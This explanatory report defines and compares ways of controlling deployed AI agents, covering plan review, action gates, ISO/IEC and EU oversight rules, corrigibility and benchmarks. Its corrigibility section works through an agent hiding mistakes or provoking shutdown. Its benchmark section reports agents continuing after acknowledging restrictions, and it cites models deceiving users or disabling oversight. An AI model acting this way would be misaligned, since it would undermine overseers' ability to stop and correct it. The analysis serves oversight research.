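# Defining and Measuring the Controllability of Deployed AI Agents

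## What it means to control an AI agent in use

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal. Commercial agents read files, run commands, send messages and spend money on a user's behalf. Controllability is how reliably authorised people can direct, limit, stop and correct an agent while it still does useful work. The definition includes useful work because an agent that cannot do anything is easy to control but useless. Control theorists, standards bodies and researchers on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) define controllability more formally, and their definitions differ.

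An agent's mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate browsers and desktops. The same mistake by a chatbot usually stays on the screen as text.

### The loop, the model and the harness

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model assembles a text containing the user's request, some standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads this text, called its context, and produces either an answer or a tool call, which asks the software to carry out one action, such as a command, a web request or a payment. The software runs the call, adds the result to the context and passes the longer text back to the model. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer, needs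 something from a person or reaches a limit. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop as the core of every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop.

Since each result can change the next step, nobody can list an agent's actions in advance. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Fetching the policy is sensible, but the user had not asked for it, and it would require access to new data partway through the task.

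The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, keeps the agent's state and enforces permissions. Reid and colleagues reserve the word for the software that drives the loop and call the added tools and memory modules a scaffold, while Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails the model works under. The broader definition above is more useful for questions of control because the important distinction is between the model, which proposes actions, and the system around it, which determines whether they happen. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate the action a model selects from the permission the system ultimately exercises.

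Suppose a firm wants to require a signature for every payment above £1,000. It can write this into the agent's instructions, and the model will probably comply, but a cleverly worded email might cause it not to. Or the firm can have the harness refuse any payment call above £1,000, regardless of what the model produces. The second method is stronger, but only for calls that the harness can recognise. If the agent can also operate a web browser, it may make the payment by clicking a button on the bank's website, which a rule about payment calls will not catch. Chen and colleagues describe a general trade-off between clicks and typed commands. Software can check little of what a click means, even though the click may confirm something destructive. Typed commands are easier to log, but a single one can affect a great many files.

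Harnesses also limit the agent's loop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build such systems, lists maximum step counts, cost ceilings and timeouts among the usual limits.

Some control nevertheless comes from the model's training. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing over making assumptions. The company reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, but if they hold more widely, much of the control that users experience depends on a trained tendency to ask, which no rule in the harness guarantees.

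### Who holds the control

Four parties can share control of an AI agent in use. The model developer trains the model, which affects how readily it stops to ask questions. The product company builds the harness and the screens where people see plans and approve actions. The deploying organisation, typically an employer, connects the agent to its systems and sets limits for its staff. The user gives the agent a task and answers its questions.

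One company can fill two of these roles. Anthropic develops Claude and also sells Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Microsoft's rival product, Copilot Cowork, supports several models and automatically chooses one for each task. A customer of a product like this may not know which company trained the model doing a particular job. If models differ in how readily they stop and ask, that customer has reason to care more about what the harness enforces.

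The organisation and the user can also want different things. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* product page, users choose the folders and tools, while administrators set access by team, manage spending limits and control tool permissions by department. Zhou and colleagues find this layering typical, with organisation-wide rules that individual projects cannot override. People who use agents privately have no such layers. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers approve their own use without going through any risk or compliance function, and a small firm whose owner is also the user is in much the same position. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable, accountable party for every agent. A specification that refers to "authorised people" therefore has to define who they are for each control.

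### What products offer

Makers of office agents usually specify control in terms of plans, approvals, results and data. Microsoft, for example, says that Copilot Cowork plans the steps, pauses for approval at key checkpoints, returns finished work for review, and keeps data in the customer's tenant (the customer's own partition of Microsoft's cloud) under existing permissions.

This four-part description comes from product practice and is not an established definition. *Controllability*, a glossary entry by the workplace AI vendor Glean, defines the term through transparency, intervention, monitoring with feedback, and audit trails, but omits plan review and rules for data. The closest match is in *The AI Agent Report* by Productive, which sells software to agencies and professional services firms. Productive surveyed 256 of its users and interviewed nine in early 2026. They wanted to see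 what an agent is doing and why, to review outputs before they take effect, to pause, adjust or undo actions, and to know which data the agent can reach. Because Productive was asking its own customers while planning new AI features, the report is decent evidence of what those customers want, but not of whether the controls work.

In plan review, the agent shows the user its intended steps before starting work, and the user can accept, edit or reject them. Anthropic added a Plan Mode to Claude Code, its programming agent, because users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Anthropic also finds that people most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. Not all agents offer plan review. Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* describes an agent that breaks the request into steps and starts on them straight away.

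An action gate is a check that can block a tool call until a person, a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts calls into permitted and suspect) allows it. For instance, Copilot Cowork typically shows the user the full text of an email and waits for approval before sending it. The user can approve that one message, cancel it, or choose "always allow", which skips the prompt for similar actions in the rest of the conversation. An employer might well want a say in who can choose "always allow".

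Output inspection means checking an agent's results, and the record of how it got them, before relying on them. That record, called the trace, contains the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasoning. Inspection also influences where firms use agents. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found internal agents mostly in work whose output a person can review or a program can verify.

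Data rules limit what an agent may read, remember, retain and send, and to whom. A promise to respect existing permissions offers limited protection, because an agent that inherits a user's access can reach everything the user can. One of Productive's respondents imagined asking an agent to summarise recent attachments and having it share a confidential salary spreadsheet.

The four-part description leaves out a fifth function, stopping the agent and undoing its actions, even though products offer at least a way to stop. In Copilot Cowork, Microsoft distinguishes between pausing after the current step, interrupting a step midway, and cancelling the task. Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo completed ones, such as sending an email.

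### Autonomy as a design choice

How much of this control a person exercises depends on the role the product gives them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's remaining role.

At L1 the user is an operator, who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. At L2 the user is a collaborator. Both sides plan and work, and the user can edit the plan directly or take over the agent's part at any time. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads, and the user can comment, request changes or pause it, but may have no way to take over the work. At L4 the user is an approver. The agent involves them only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached an action that requires consent. At L5 the user is an observer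 with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

If a product description includes the phrase "the agent shows its plan", the agent could be at L2, L3 or L4. An L2 user can rewrite the plan, an L3 user can ask for a new version, and an L4 user can only read it. A buyer therefore has to ask what users can do if they disagree with the plan.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and that the level does not follow from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unwatched in the background all day. Zhou and colleagues take a similar view from the engineering side and treat autonomy as a setting of the harness that can vary by task, tool and organisational policy. On this view, a single product can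 have several levels of autonomy at once, such as when it reads a calendar freely but asks before sending an invitation.

The separation from capability is less clear in testing. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose to run an agent on a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement round by round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The involvement it needed then sets its level. An incompetent agent built to run unattended would fail the first round and be rated below L5, even though its design only lets the user watch. The procedure seems to measure how much help an agent needs, which depends partly on its capability. This doesn't undermine their definition, but a buyer who wants to know a product's level would do better to look at what the harness permits.

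An agent's level also does not measure how dangerous it is. The same three researchers judge that an L5 agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval.

### Forty invoices

Suppose a small firm gives a bookkeeping agent access to its mailbox, accounting system and bank account. The owner set up the agent and so acts for the deploying organisation. The office manager, as the user, tells the agent to pay 40 supplier invoices. The agent has to find each invoice in the mailbox, match it to an entry in the accounts, pay it and record the payment.

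The same model with the same three connections could be an L1, L4 or L5 product. In an L1 product, the manager works through the invoices and occasionally asks for a summary of one. An L4 product pays the invoices and consults the manager only about suppliers it has no record of. An L5 product runs overnight and leaves a log.

Data rules apply before the loop begins. The owner can confine the agent to a folder of invoices or give it access to the whole mailbox, including payroll letters and correspondence with the firm's solicitor, and can decide whether the agent may write to addresses outside the firm. Plan review comes next. The manager reads that the agent intends to pay all 40 invoices today, notices that a dozen are not due until next month, and changes the plan. The plan cannot show anything the agent has yet to read. For example, the 23rd invoice might come with a fraudulent email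 announcing new bank details for the supplier. The email might also contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in content an agent reads and intended to redirect it from the user's task.

An action gate is the right control for catching that payment. The manager could approve all 40 payments one at a time, but would probably be approving them without reading well before the 23rd. A rule in the harness could instead let through payments to accounts the firm has paid before and hold the others for a person to review, which would make the fraudulent one easy to notice.

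Output inspection comes last. The manager compares the list of payments with the bank statement and the trace, and discovers that one supplier sent the same invoice twice and the agent paid both copies, but the money has already left the account. If the agent had only prepared the payments in the bank's system for someone to release, the manager could have checked all 40 in one sitting before any took effect, and the inspection would have served as a gate.

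The manager might instead notice a problem after the 12th payment and stop the agent. The remaining 28 invoices then stay unpaid. A correcting entry fixes the accounts in a minute, but getting back any of the 12 payments already made depends on the bank and the recipients.

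## Choosing a definition of controllability

Nobody can test a requirement that an agent "must be controllable" until someone defines "controllable." A control engineer would check whether inputs can move the system from any state to any other. A standards auditor would check whether a person can see what the agent is doing and change it, while an alignment researcher would look for signs that the agent resists correction. A bookkeeping agent could pass one of these tests and fail the others.

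### The control engineer's definition

Control theory is the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats. A system has a state, a list of numbers that captures everything relevant to its future behaviour, and an input, which the operator chooses. The system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some sequence of inputs takes it from the first to the second in finite time.

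For a linear system that moves in steps, engineers write

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k$$

where x is the state, u is the input, the matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input enters. If the state has n numbers, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, ..., A^(n-1)B] has rank n. In other words, its columns must point in enough different directions to combine into any state at all.

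Take a trolley on a rail, with a position and a speed as its two state numbers. Each second the position grows by the current speed, and a motor adds u to the speed. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns B and AB point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the trolley is controllable. To move it from rest at 0 metres to rest at 10 metres, the operator adds 10 metres per second to its speed in the first second and subtracts the same amount in the next. If the motor is replaced with a device that shifts the trolley along the rail but cannot change its speed, B and AB both become (1, 0) and the rank falls to 1. The operator can still put the trolley anywhere for a moment, but if it is rolling at 3 metres per second, no input can stop it.

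A companion property is observability. A system is observable if the operator can work out its state from its outputs and the known inputs. If C describes what the sensors measure, a system with two state numbers is observable when C and CA, stacked, have rank 2. A position sensor has C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1), which passes the test because the operator can work out the speed from two successive positions. A speedometer has C = (0, 1) and CA = (0, 1), which fails because the rank is only 1. With only a speedometer, the motorised trolley is therefore controllable but not observable. Some inputs would take it to the 10-metre mark, but an operator who doesn't know where it started can't tell which ones.

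Researchers have applied these ideas to language models by treating the model as the system and the prompt as the input. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines a system as controllable only if it can reach every state from every starting state. *GenCtrl* (2026) extends the approach to dialogues and gives statistical bounds for estimating what a user can reach. The language and image models in its experiments were rarely controllable, even on simple tasks.

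The strict definition is too demanding for a commercial agent, because any agent that can take an irreversible action fails it. Once the bookkeeping agent has sent an email, for example, no input can restore the state in which nobody had received it. The definition also does not distinguish the owner's inputs from a fraudster's. An agent could therefore satisfy it even if a fraudster could use prompt injection to put the agent into any state, which would be a serious security risk. A more useful requirement would be that an authorised person can bring the agent from any state it can get into to one of a few acceptable states, such as paused or stopped, within a set time.

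### The international specification

A definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC comes close to that requirement. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in an AI system's functioning. The system must represent its state to the controller well enough for control to be possible, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. These conditions are practical versions of observability and controllability, but they don't require every state to be reachable.

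This specification defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent, so a supervising program would qualify and a firm could meet both conditions with no person watching. ISO/IEC also assumes that an AI system does not control itself and treats the part that provides control as a separate system. On that reading, a model's trained tendency to request confirmation before acting would not count towards controllability, even if it is useful.

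An evaluator would start by listing the agent's states, such as planning, waiting for approval, working and paused. ISO/IEC recommends that each state last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people through logs or similar means, and be reachable through defined operations. The list will have gaps, since ISO/IEC accepts that systems built on deep learning can always have unidentified states. It classes uncertain states as unsafe and defines an out-of-control state, in which the system cannot listen for control instructions or cannot carry them out.

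Much of the specification concerns transferring control from one controller to another. Suppose the office manager goes home while the agent is working and the owner takes over. The owner needs access to the same controls, and perhaps confirmation that the handover has happened. ISO/IEC calls for estimating in advance the time, energy and other resources the handover uses, as well as its effects on the surroundings. Uncertainty can arise on both sides. The agent may be halfway through a payment, and the owner may not know which invoices it has already paid. The specification therefore covers verification and validation of control, including functional tests, non-functional tests and retrospective checks.

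ISO/IEC treats success and safety as separate. In one of its examples, a credit assessment system wrongly blocks a loan, so it has failed at its job but has not entered an unsafe state. A system can also be unsafe while operating exactly as specified. An agent's task success rate is therefore poor evidence of its controllability.

### Human oversight in European law

ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button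 or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The article covers only high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. It would not normally cover an agent that pays a firm's suppliers, but it could cover the same agent if the firm used it to rank job applicants. The duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

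An evaluator using Article 14 would have to test people as well as software, because a working stop button does not satisfy the article if the overseer cannot tell when to press it.

### Agents that might resist

ISO/IEC's conditions concern whether a system can accept instructions. Alignment researchers have also asked whether an agent might have reasons to avoid receiving them. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction in at least four ways. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the breakage, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it creates new subsystems or changes itself.

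One way to study controllability is to give an agent a shutdown button. The agent maximises its expected utility, a score it earns from its normal work if nobody presses the button and from shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by hiding a mistake, but this reduces the value of its work by 1 point. If shutting down is worth nothing, the agent expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 points if it is honest and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points if it hides the mistake, so it hides the mistake.

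A large reward for shutting down creates the opposite problem. If the reward is 20 points, an honest agent expects 15. If the agent can alarm its programmers into pressing the button with 90% probability, again losing 1 point, it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. If the reward is 10 points, the agent expects 10 from honesty, 9.1 from concealment and 9.9 from provocation, so it has no reason to prevent or provoke a shutdown.

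Soares and colleagues use this kind of balance to make the agent indifferent to its shutdown button. But an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button. They want the agent to shut down on command, neither prevent nor cause a button press, build only subagents and successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They found no proposal that demonstrably met all these requirements. Penalties for deception don't meet them either, because the agent would still gain by finding forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover.

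Commercial agents run on language models, which nobody programs with a utility function of this kind, so the calculation does not predict that they will resist. It does suggest testing whether an agent will hide an error, disable a safeguard or start a subagent that the shutdown command cannot reach when given the opportunity. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a shorter definition, in which a corrigible agent follows its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

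Safe interruptibility deals with the narrower problem of what an agent learns from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside is then worth 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody meant the interruptions to teach it that.

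Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and to prevent it from affecting what the agent learns about the task. After an interruption signal, the agent follows the replacement policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise, and θ rises towards 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still ends up as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. Q-learning, a standard learning method, has this property under suitable conditions because it calculates each action's value using the best action available next. Sarsa, a related method, needs a modification because it uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced that action.

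Under the guarantee, the agent sometimes ignores the button while θ is below 1, because constant interruption could prevent it from exploring enough to learn. No buyer would accept that from a payments agent. The warehouse problem could still arise if a vendor trained new versions on records of customers' sessions. If training scored every stopped session as a failure, it might favour agents that give users fewer reasons to stop them, for example by showing them less information.

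### A benchmark for yielding to authority

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, published in May, apply the idea of yielding to current agents. On their definition, a system is controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it stays as useful as usual when nobody sends one. They set five requirements:

- **Authority:** higher-priority control signals override the task.
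- **Interruptibility:** a stop takes effect in time and prevents the agent from continuing by another route.
- **Runtime enforceability:** control binds the system during use, rather than only shaping it in training.
- **Persistence:** a restriction survives long tasks, many turns and prompt injection.
- **Auditability:** people can inspect control decisions afterwards.

The ControlBench benchmark has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories of security violation, such as gaining unauthorised access or tampering with software. Each task combines an objective, a control condition, a forbidden behaviour and a criterion for judging the result. The main measure is a failure-to-yield rate, the share of trials in which an agent continues despite an explicit instruction to stop or a stated restriction.

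Li and colleagues ran the tasks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent failed in 63% of trials without added safeguards, 58% with a set of public safety instructions known as skills, and 59% with a system that selected skills automatically. For tasks that involved gathering internal information, the rates were 93%, 90% and 91%. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then continued using a different method.

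These figures probably do not measure whether an agent yields to authority. The researchers generated candidate tasks with jailbreak strategies, which are ways of wording a harmful request so that a model will comply. In their published examples, a single request contains a disguised attack, and no separate person tells the agent to stop. An AI judge then decided whether the agent's behaviour was harmful, based on inputs that included the attack's goal, its category and the jailbreak method. The description of those inputs does not mention the control condition. An agent that refused every request would score zero, the best possible score, and so would one that recognised attacks well but ignored a user who told it to stop tidying a folder. The benchmark seems mainly to measure whether agents refuse harmful requests, though it also provides some evidence about whether they follow stated restrictions.

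Their definition also requires ordinary usefulness, but they report no results on harmless tasks, so readers cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce it. The small improvement is also hard to interpret because the unprotected agent had 900 seconds per session and up to eight retries, while the protected agents had 600 seconds and five retries, and less time may mean fewer chances to do harm. Because the safeguards worked largely through additional instructions to the model, the results support the case against relying on instructions alone, but they do not show how well a harness that blocks tool calls would perform.

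A cleaner test would use harmless tasks. The evaluator would run each task with and without an authorised person trying to stop or restrict the agent, and record whether the agent complies and whether it finishes the task when nobody intervenes.

### Controllability as steering

Some researchers instead use "controllability" to mean the ability to adjust how a model behaves. Their usual method, steering, adds a set of numbers to the model's internal activity while it generates text, to push it towards a chosen behaviour. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can change a model's language, sentiment and personality. Control often weakened as the target became more specific. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the best steering method scored 2.94 for general aims and 1.72 for exact wording, on a scale from 0 to 4, while ordinary prompts stayed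 near 3.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) extends this work to agents. Despite its similar name, it measures something different from ControlBench. One part tests whether steering can get an agent to call a tool when it has the information it needs, ask for missing information, and call no tool when none fits. Other parts cover simple instructions, mathematical reasoning, the length of that reasoning, and recognition of unsafe actions. Across three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, prompting scored 90% to 96% on the simple instructions, while the best steering methods scored 28% to 39%. Steering did slightly better than prompting on tool use over several turns, but the top score was only 10.5%.

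These results matter to developers who want agents to ask at the right moments. They do not show whether a user can stop an agent or prevent a payment, so a buyer who sees "controllability" in a model's test results should check how the tester defined the term.

### The definitions beside the product controls

The table lists these definitions alongside the four controls that product makers usually offer. "Cooperative" means that the control relies on the agent to comply.

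| Definition or control | Who holds control | Is the agent assumed cooperative? | When control acts | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory | Whoever supplies the input | The question does not arise | At every step | Some state is out of reach |
| ISO/IEC specification | An authorised person or external agent | Yes, it accepts instructions | During operation and handover | The controller cannot see or change the state |
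| Article 14 | Human overseers | Not specified | During use | Overseers cannot understand, override or stop the system |
| Corrigibility, from Soares and colleagues | The programmers | No | Whenever they try to correct it | The agent resists, deceives or builds successors that do |
| Safe interruptibility, from Orseau and Armstrong | An operator or automatic trigger | No, it may learn to avoid stops | During learning | Interruptions distort what it learns |
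| Runtime controllability, from Li and colleagues | Whoever has higher-priority authority | No | During a task | The agent continues despite a stop or restriction |
| Steering, as in Cai and colleagues | Someone with access to the model's internals | The question does not arise | As the model generates text | The behaviour does not appear, or the work gets worse |
| Plan review | The user | Yes, it follows the accepted plan | Before work starts | A bad plan passes, or the agent departs from it |
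| Action gate | A user, rule or classifier | No, if the harness enforces it | Before a tool call | A dangerous action passes, or a harmless one does not |
| Output inspection | The user or a reviewer | Partly, if the record includes the agent's own account | Before anyone relies on the result | An error goes unnoticed |
| Data rules | The organisation or user | No, if the harness enforces them | When the agent reads, stores or sends data | Data goes where it should not |

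Plan review is the product control that depends most on the agent's cooperation. A user who approves a plan cannot be sure the agent will follow it unless the harness compares later actions with the plan. Gates and data rules can work against an uncooperative agent, but only for the actions and data they cover. None of the four controls is a way to stop an agent midway, which Article 14 and most of the other definitions treat as central.

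For a commercial agent, ISO/IEC's two conditions are the best starting point because an evaluator can check them on a finished product without access to the model. The specification should also name the people with authority, whom ISO/IEC does not identify, and require useful work to continue, as Li and colleagues do. With these additions, the conditions match the working definition introduced earlier. Corrigibility is better tested separately, and it becomes more important as an agent gains the ability to interfere with its own controls.

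### Will product controls be enough?

People disagree about how much that last concern should matter. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI) that organisations can supervise agents with the methods they already use for employees. His argument does not rely on step-by-step approvals. When he tested Claude Code, he often didn't understand the commands it asked him to approve, and soon gave it blanket permission for many of them.

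Lee puts more weight on least privilege, which means giving each worker only the access the job requires. This is easier to apply to agents than to people, because a firm can run a separate copy of an agent for each task inside a sandbox, a closed environment containing only what that task needs. People then review the result before it takes effect, as software firms already do with new code. He doubts that competition will force firms to abandon review. Building a factory takes months or years, so a week spent checking an AI's blueprint adds little delay. Managers also often know things about customers or suppliers that the agent does not.

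Lee also considers agents that scheme. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found in 2024 that several models would sometimes deceive users or try to disable oversight when researchers gave them conflicting goals. He accepts the finding but points out that organisations have long dealt with employees who pursue their own interests.

Readers of Understanding AI objected that both main defences weaken as agents improve, because a more capable agent is better able to break out of a sandbox or persuade the person approving its actions. A commenter replied that many software developers could get around the restrictions they work under, and that employers manage this without trouble. But an employee who does so risks dismissal or prosecution, and it is unclear what would deter an agent in the same way.

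Another commenter argued that human review could not keep up with the volume of work from systems only slightly better than top human experts, but 100 times faster and 10,000 times cheaper. This objection is harder for Lee to answer, since his factory example depends on decisions being few and slow. One reader expected staff to trust a system that their managers call superhuman. The reply was that lawyers who filed unchecked AI output got into trouble and the profession learned to check, though that kind of learning works when mistakes are visible and survivable.

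Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule out full autonomy in advance. They rank systems by how much of the program's behaviour the model determines, from processing text to writing and running new code, and argue that risks to people grow as users cede control. They consider values such as privacy, security and accuracy, and find no clear benefit from full autonomy. They see a better balance of benefit and risk in semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control. They cite as a warning a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People found the error by comparing separate warning systems.

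It is unclear where Mitchell and colleagues draw the line for full autonomy. In their text, a fully autonomous agent writes and executes code "beyond predefined constraints", but in their table of levels it only has to create and execute new code. Their position would rule out ordinary programming agents under the table's definition, but under the text's it would allow one that runs in a sandbox, which is what Lee recommends. Both sides therefore agree that people should set the boundaries, but they disagree about how confident anyone can be that the boundaries will hold. Mitchell and colleagues want reliable override systems and new ways to verify that agents cannot override human constraints. Lee expects firms to learn largely by trial and error, and says he does not really believe in superintelligence.

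Lee's case is strongest for programming, where an agent can do nearly all its work on copies and a firm can roll back a bad change. The bookkeeping agent needs a real mailbox and a real bank account, so it couldn't do its job in a sandbox that blocked both. The firm can still have it prepare payments for a person to release, but the protection then depends on how well that person checks them. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so a test of the controls with one model is weak evidence of how well they will work with the next. If a product switches models automatically, the number of mistakes and the difficulty of spotting them can change without the firm noticing.

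## Reviewing the agent's plan before it starts

A user can correct a plan in a sentence or two, while correcting finished work can take hours, and some actions can't be undone. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for having the user and the agent agree on a plan before any work begins. This review helps only if mistakes are visible in the plan, the user looks for them, and the agent follows the plan the user approved.

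### What a plan has to contain

An agent may misunderstand the goal it is given or ignore part of it. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) therefore want users to be able to check what the agent took the goal to be. In their example, an agent asked to fix a software bug might miss the requirement that the fix work with older versions, or might plan to change the source code but forget the tests.

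A reviewable plan starts with the goal as the agent understands it, followed by the steps in order. It should also list the agent's assumptions, the systems it will access or change, any irreversible steps, and when it will check back with the user. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, each step of a plan has only a title, some details and the name of a sub-agent, so an assumption appears only if the model happens to write it down.

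Suppose the bookkeeping agent, told to pay 40 supplier invoices, produces this plan:

1. Find the invoices in the mailbox.
2. Match them to the accounts.
3. Pay them.
4. Record the payments.

The office manager could catch a gross error here, such as recording payments before making them, but not much else. A fuller plan for the same work gives the manager more to object to:

| Part of the plan | The agent's draft | What the manager can notice |
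|---|---|---|
| Goal as understood | Pay all 40 invoices today | A dozen are not due until next month |
| Steps | Match each invoice to the accounts by supplier and amount, pay it, record it | Nothing compares invoice numbers, so the agent could pay a duplicate |
| Assumptions | A supplier's latest email has its current bank details | Anyone who can imitate a supplier can redirect a payment |
| Systems touched | Whole mailbox, accounts, bank | The mailbox includes payroll letters, which the job does not require |
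| Irreversible steps | 40 bank transfers | The agent could prepare the transfers for a person to release |
| Returns to the user if | An invoice has no entry in the accounts | Changed bank details are not on the list |

The second plan is better for review because the manager can see what is wrong with it, including the assumption that would let a fraudulent email succeed. It is no better than the first plan as a way of paying invoices.

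Too much detail can make a plan harder to review, though. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI thought its plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. A sensible layout would put the goal, assumptions and irreversible steps first and let the user expand the routine ones. In *Designing For Agentic AI*, a guide for product designers, Yocco also recommends plain language, so that users read "Cancel flight AA123 to San Francisco" instead of a software function's name.

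### How products present plans

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan, but cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. Anthropic documents one exception, for terminal sessions in which the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions. Shell commands that are not read-only can also run during planning if a classifier or, in some sessions, the user allows them.

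The user can edit the plan in a text editor, send it back with comments or approve it. The approval option they choose also determines how closely they will check the work that follows. One option normally starts auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, and another has the user approve each edit. Users may approve some plans by accident, because the keys that usually switch modes approve the plan when the approval prompt is open.

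In Magentic-UI, the user plans together with the lead agent, the Orchestrator. If a request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks a question. It then drafts a plan, which the user can edit directly, comment on or have redrafted until they press "Accept". This lets people add knowledge the agent lacks. For instance, a user who wants a laptop charger may know that only the manufacturer sells it, and can correct a plan to search Amazon. In the study, seven of the 12 participants edited plans before work started, usually to add personal preferences.

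When a user asks for a new draft, the model may change steps the user was happy with. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of revising plans. When a model rewrote the whole plan, it left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average. On mathematics problems, 84% of the rewritten plans led to the right answer, against 66% for the best method that revised only a selected part. Rewriting the whole plan therefore seems reasonable, but one participant in the user study compared it to rolling dice, and another asked to see the differences between drafts. Without seeing those differences, a user may approve a second draft after reading only the first.

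### Whether the plan binds the agent

A plan that exists only as text in the agent's context is advice. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent, using four models and eight planning conditions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. They scored compliance as

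$$PC = (P \times O \times F)^{1/3}$$

where P is the share of planned phases that occur, O is the share that occur in the right order, and F falls below 1 if the agent adds phases. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result has P = 0.5, O = 0.5 and F = 1, which gives a score of 0.63. That may look tolerable, but the agent has skipped all the testing. Anyone judging control should check which steps are missing as well as the average.

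Compliance varied with the model. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easier problems. Devstral-small reproduced bugs before patching even when the plan reversed the order. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models solve more problems, which fits the idea that a plan loses influence as the context fills up. The researchers started with the standard plan that came with the agent software, then removed, added or reordered phases. Since the agents did not write these plans and the models were small or are now old, the rates may not apply to a current agent following its own plan.

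Some departures from the plan were useful. In a few cases, agents solved a problem only without the plan, because the plan had led them to write a faulty test and repeatedly try to pass it. Strictly enforcing a plan can also cause failures. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the harness carried out exactly one action for each main step. One plan put two currency transactions into a single step, so the agent missed one of them. None of the participants who lacked editing tools got the right result, and nobody could reopen the plan once execution began.

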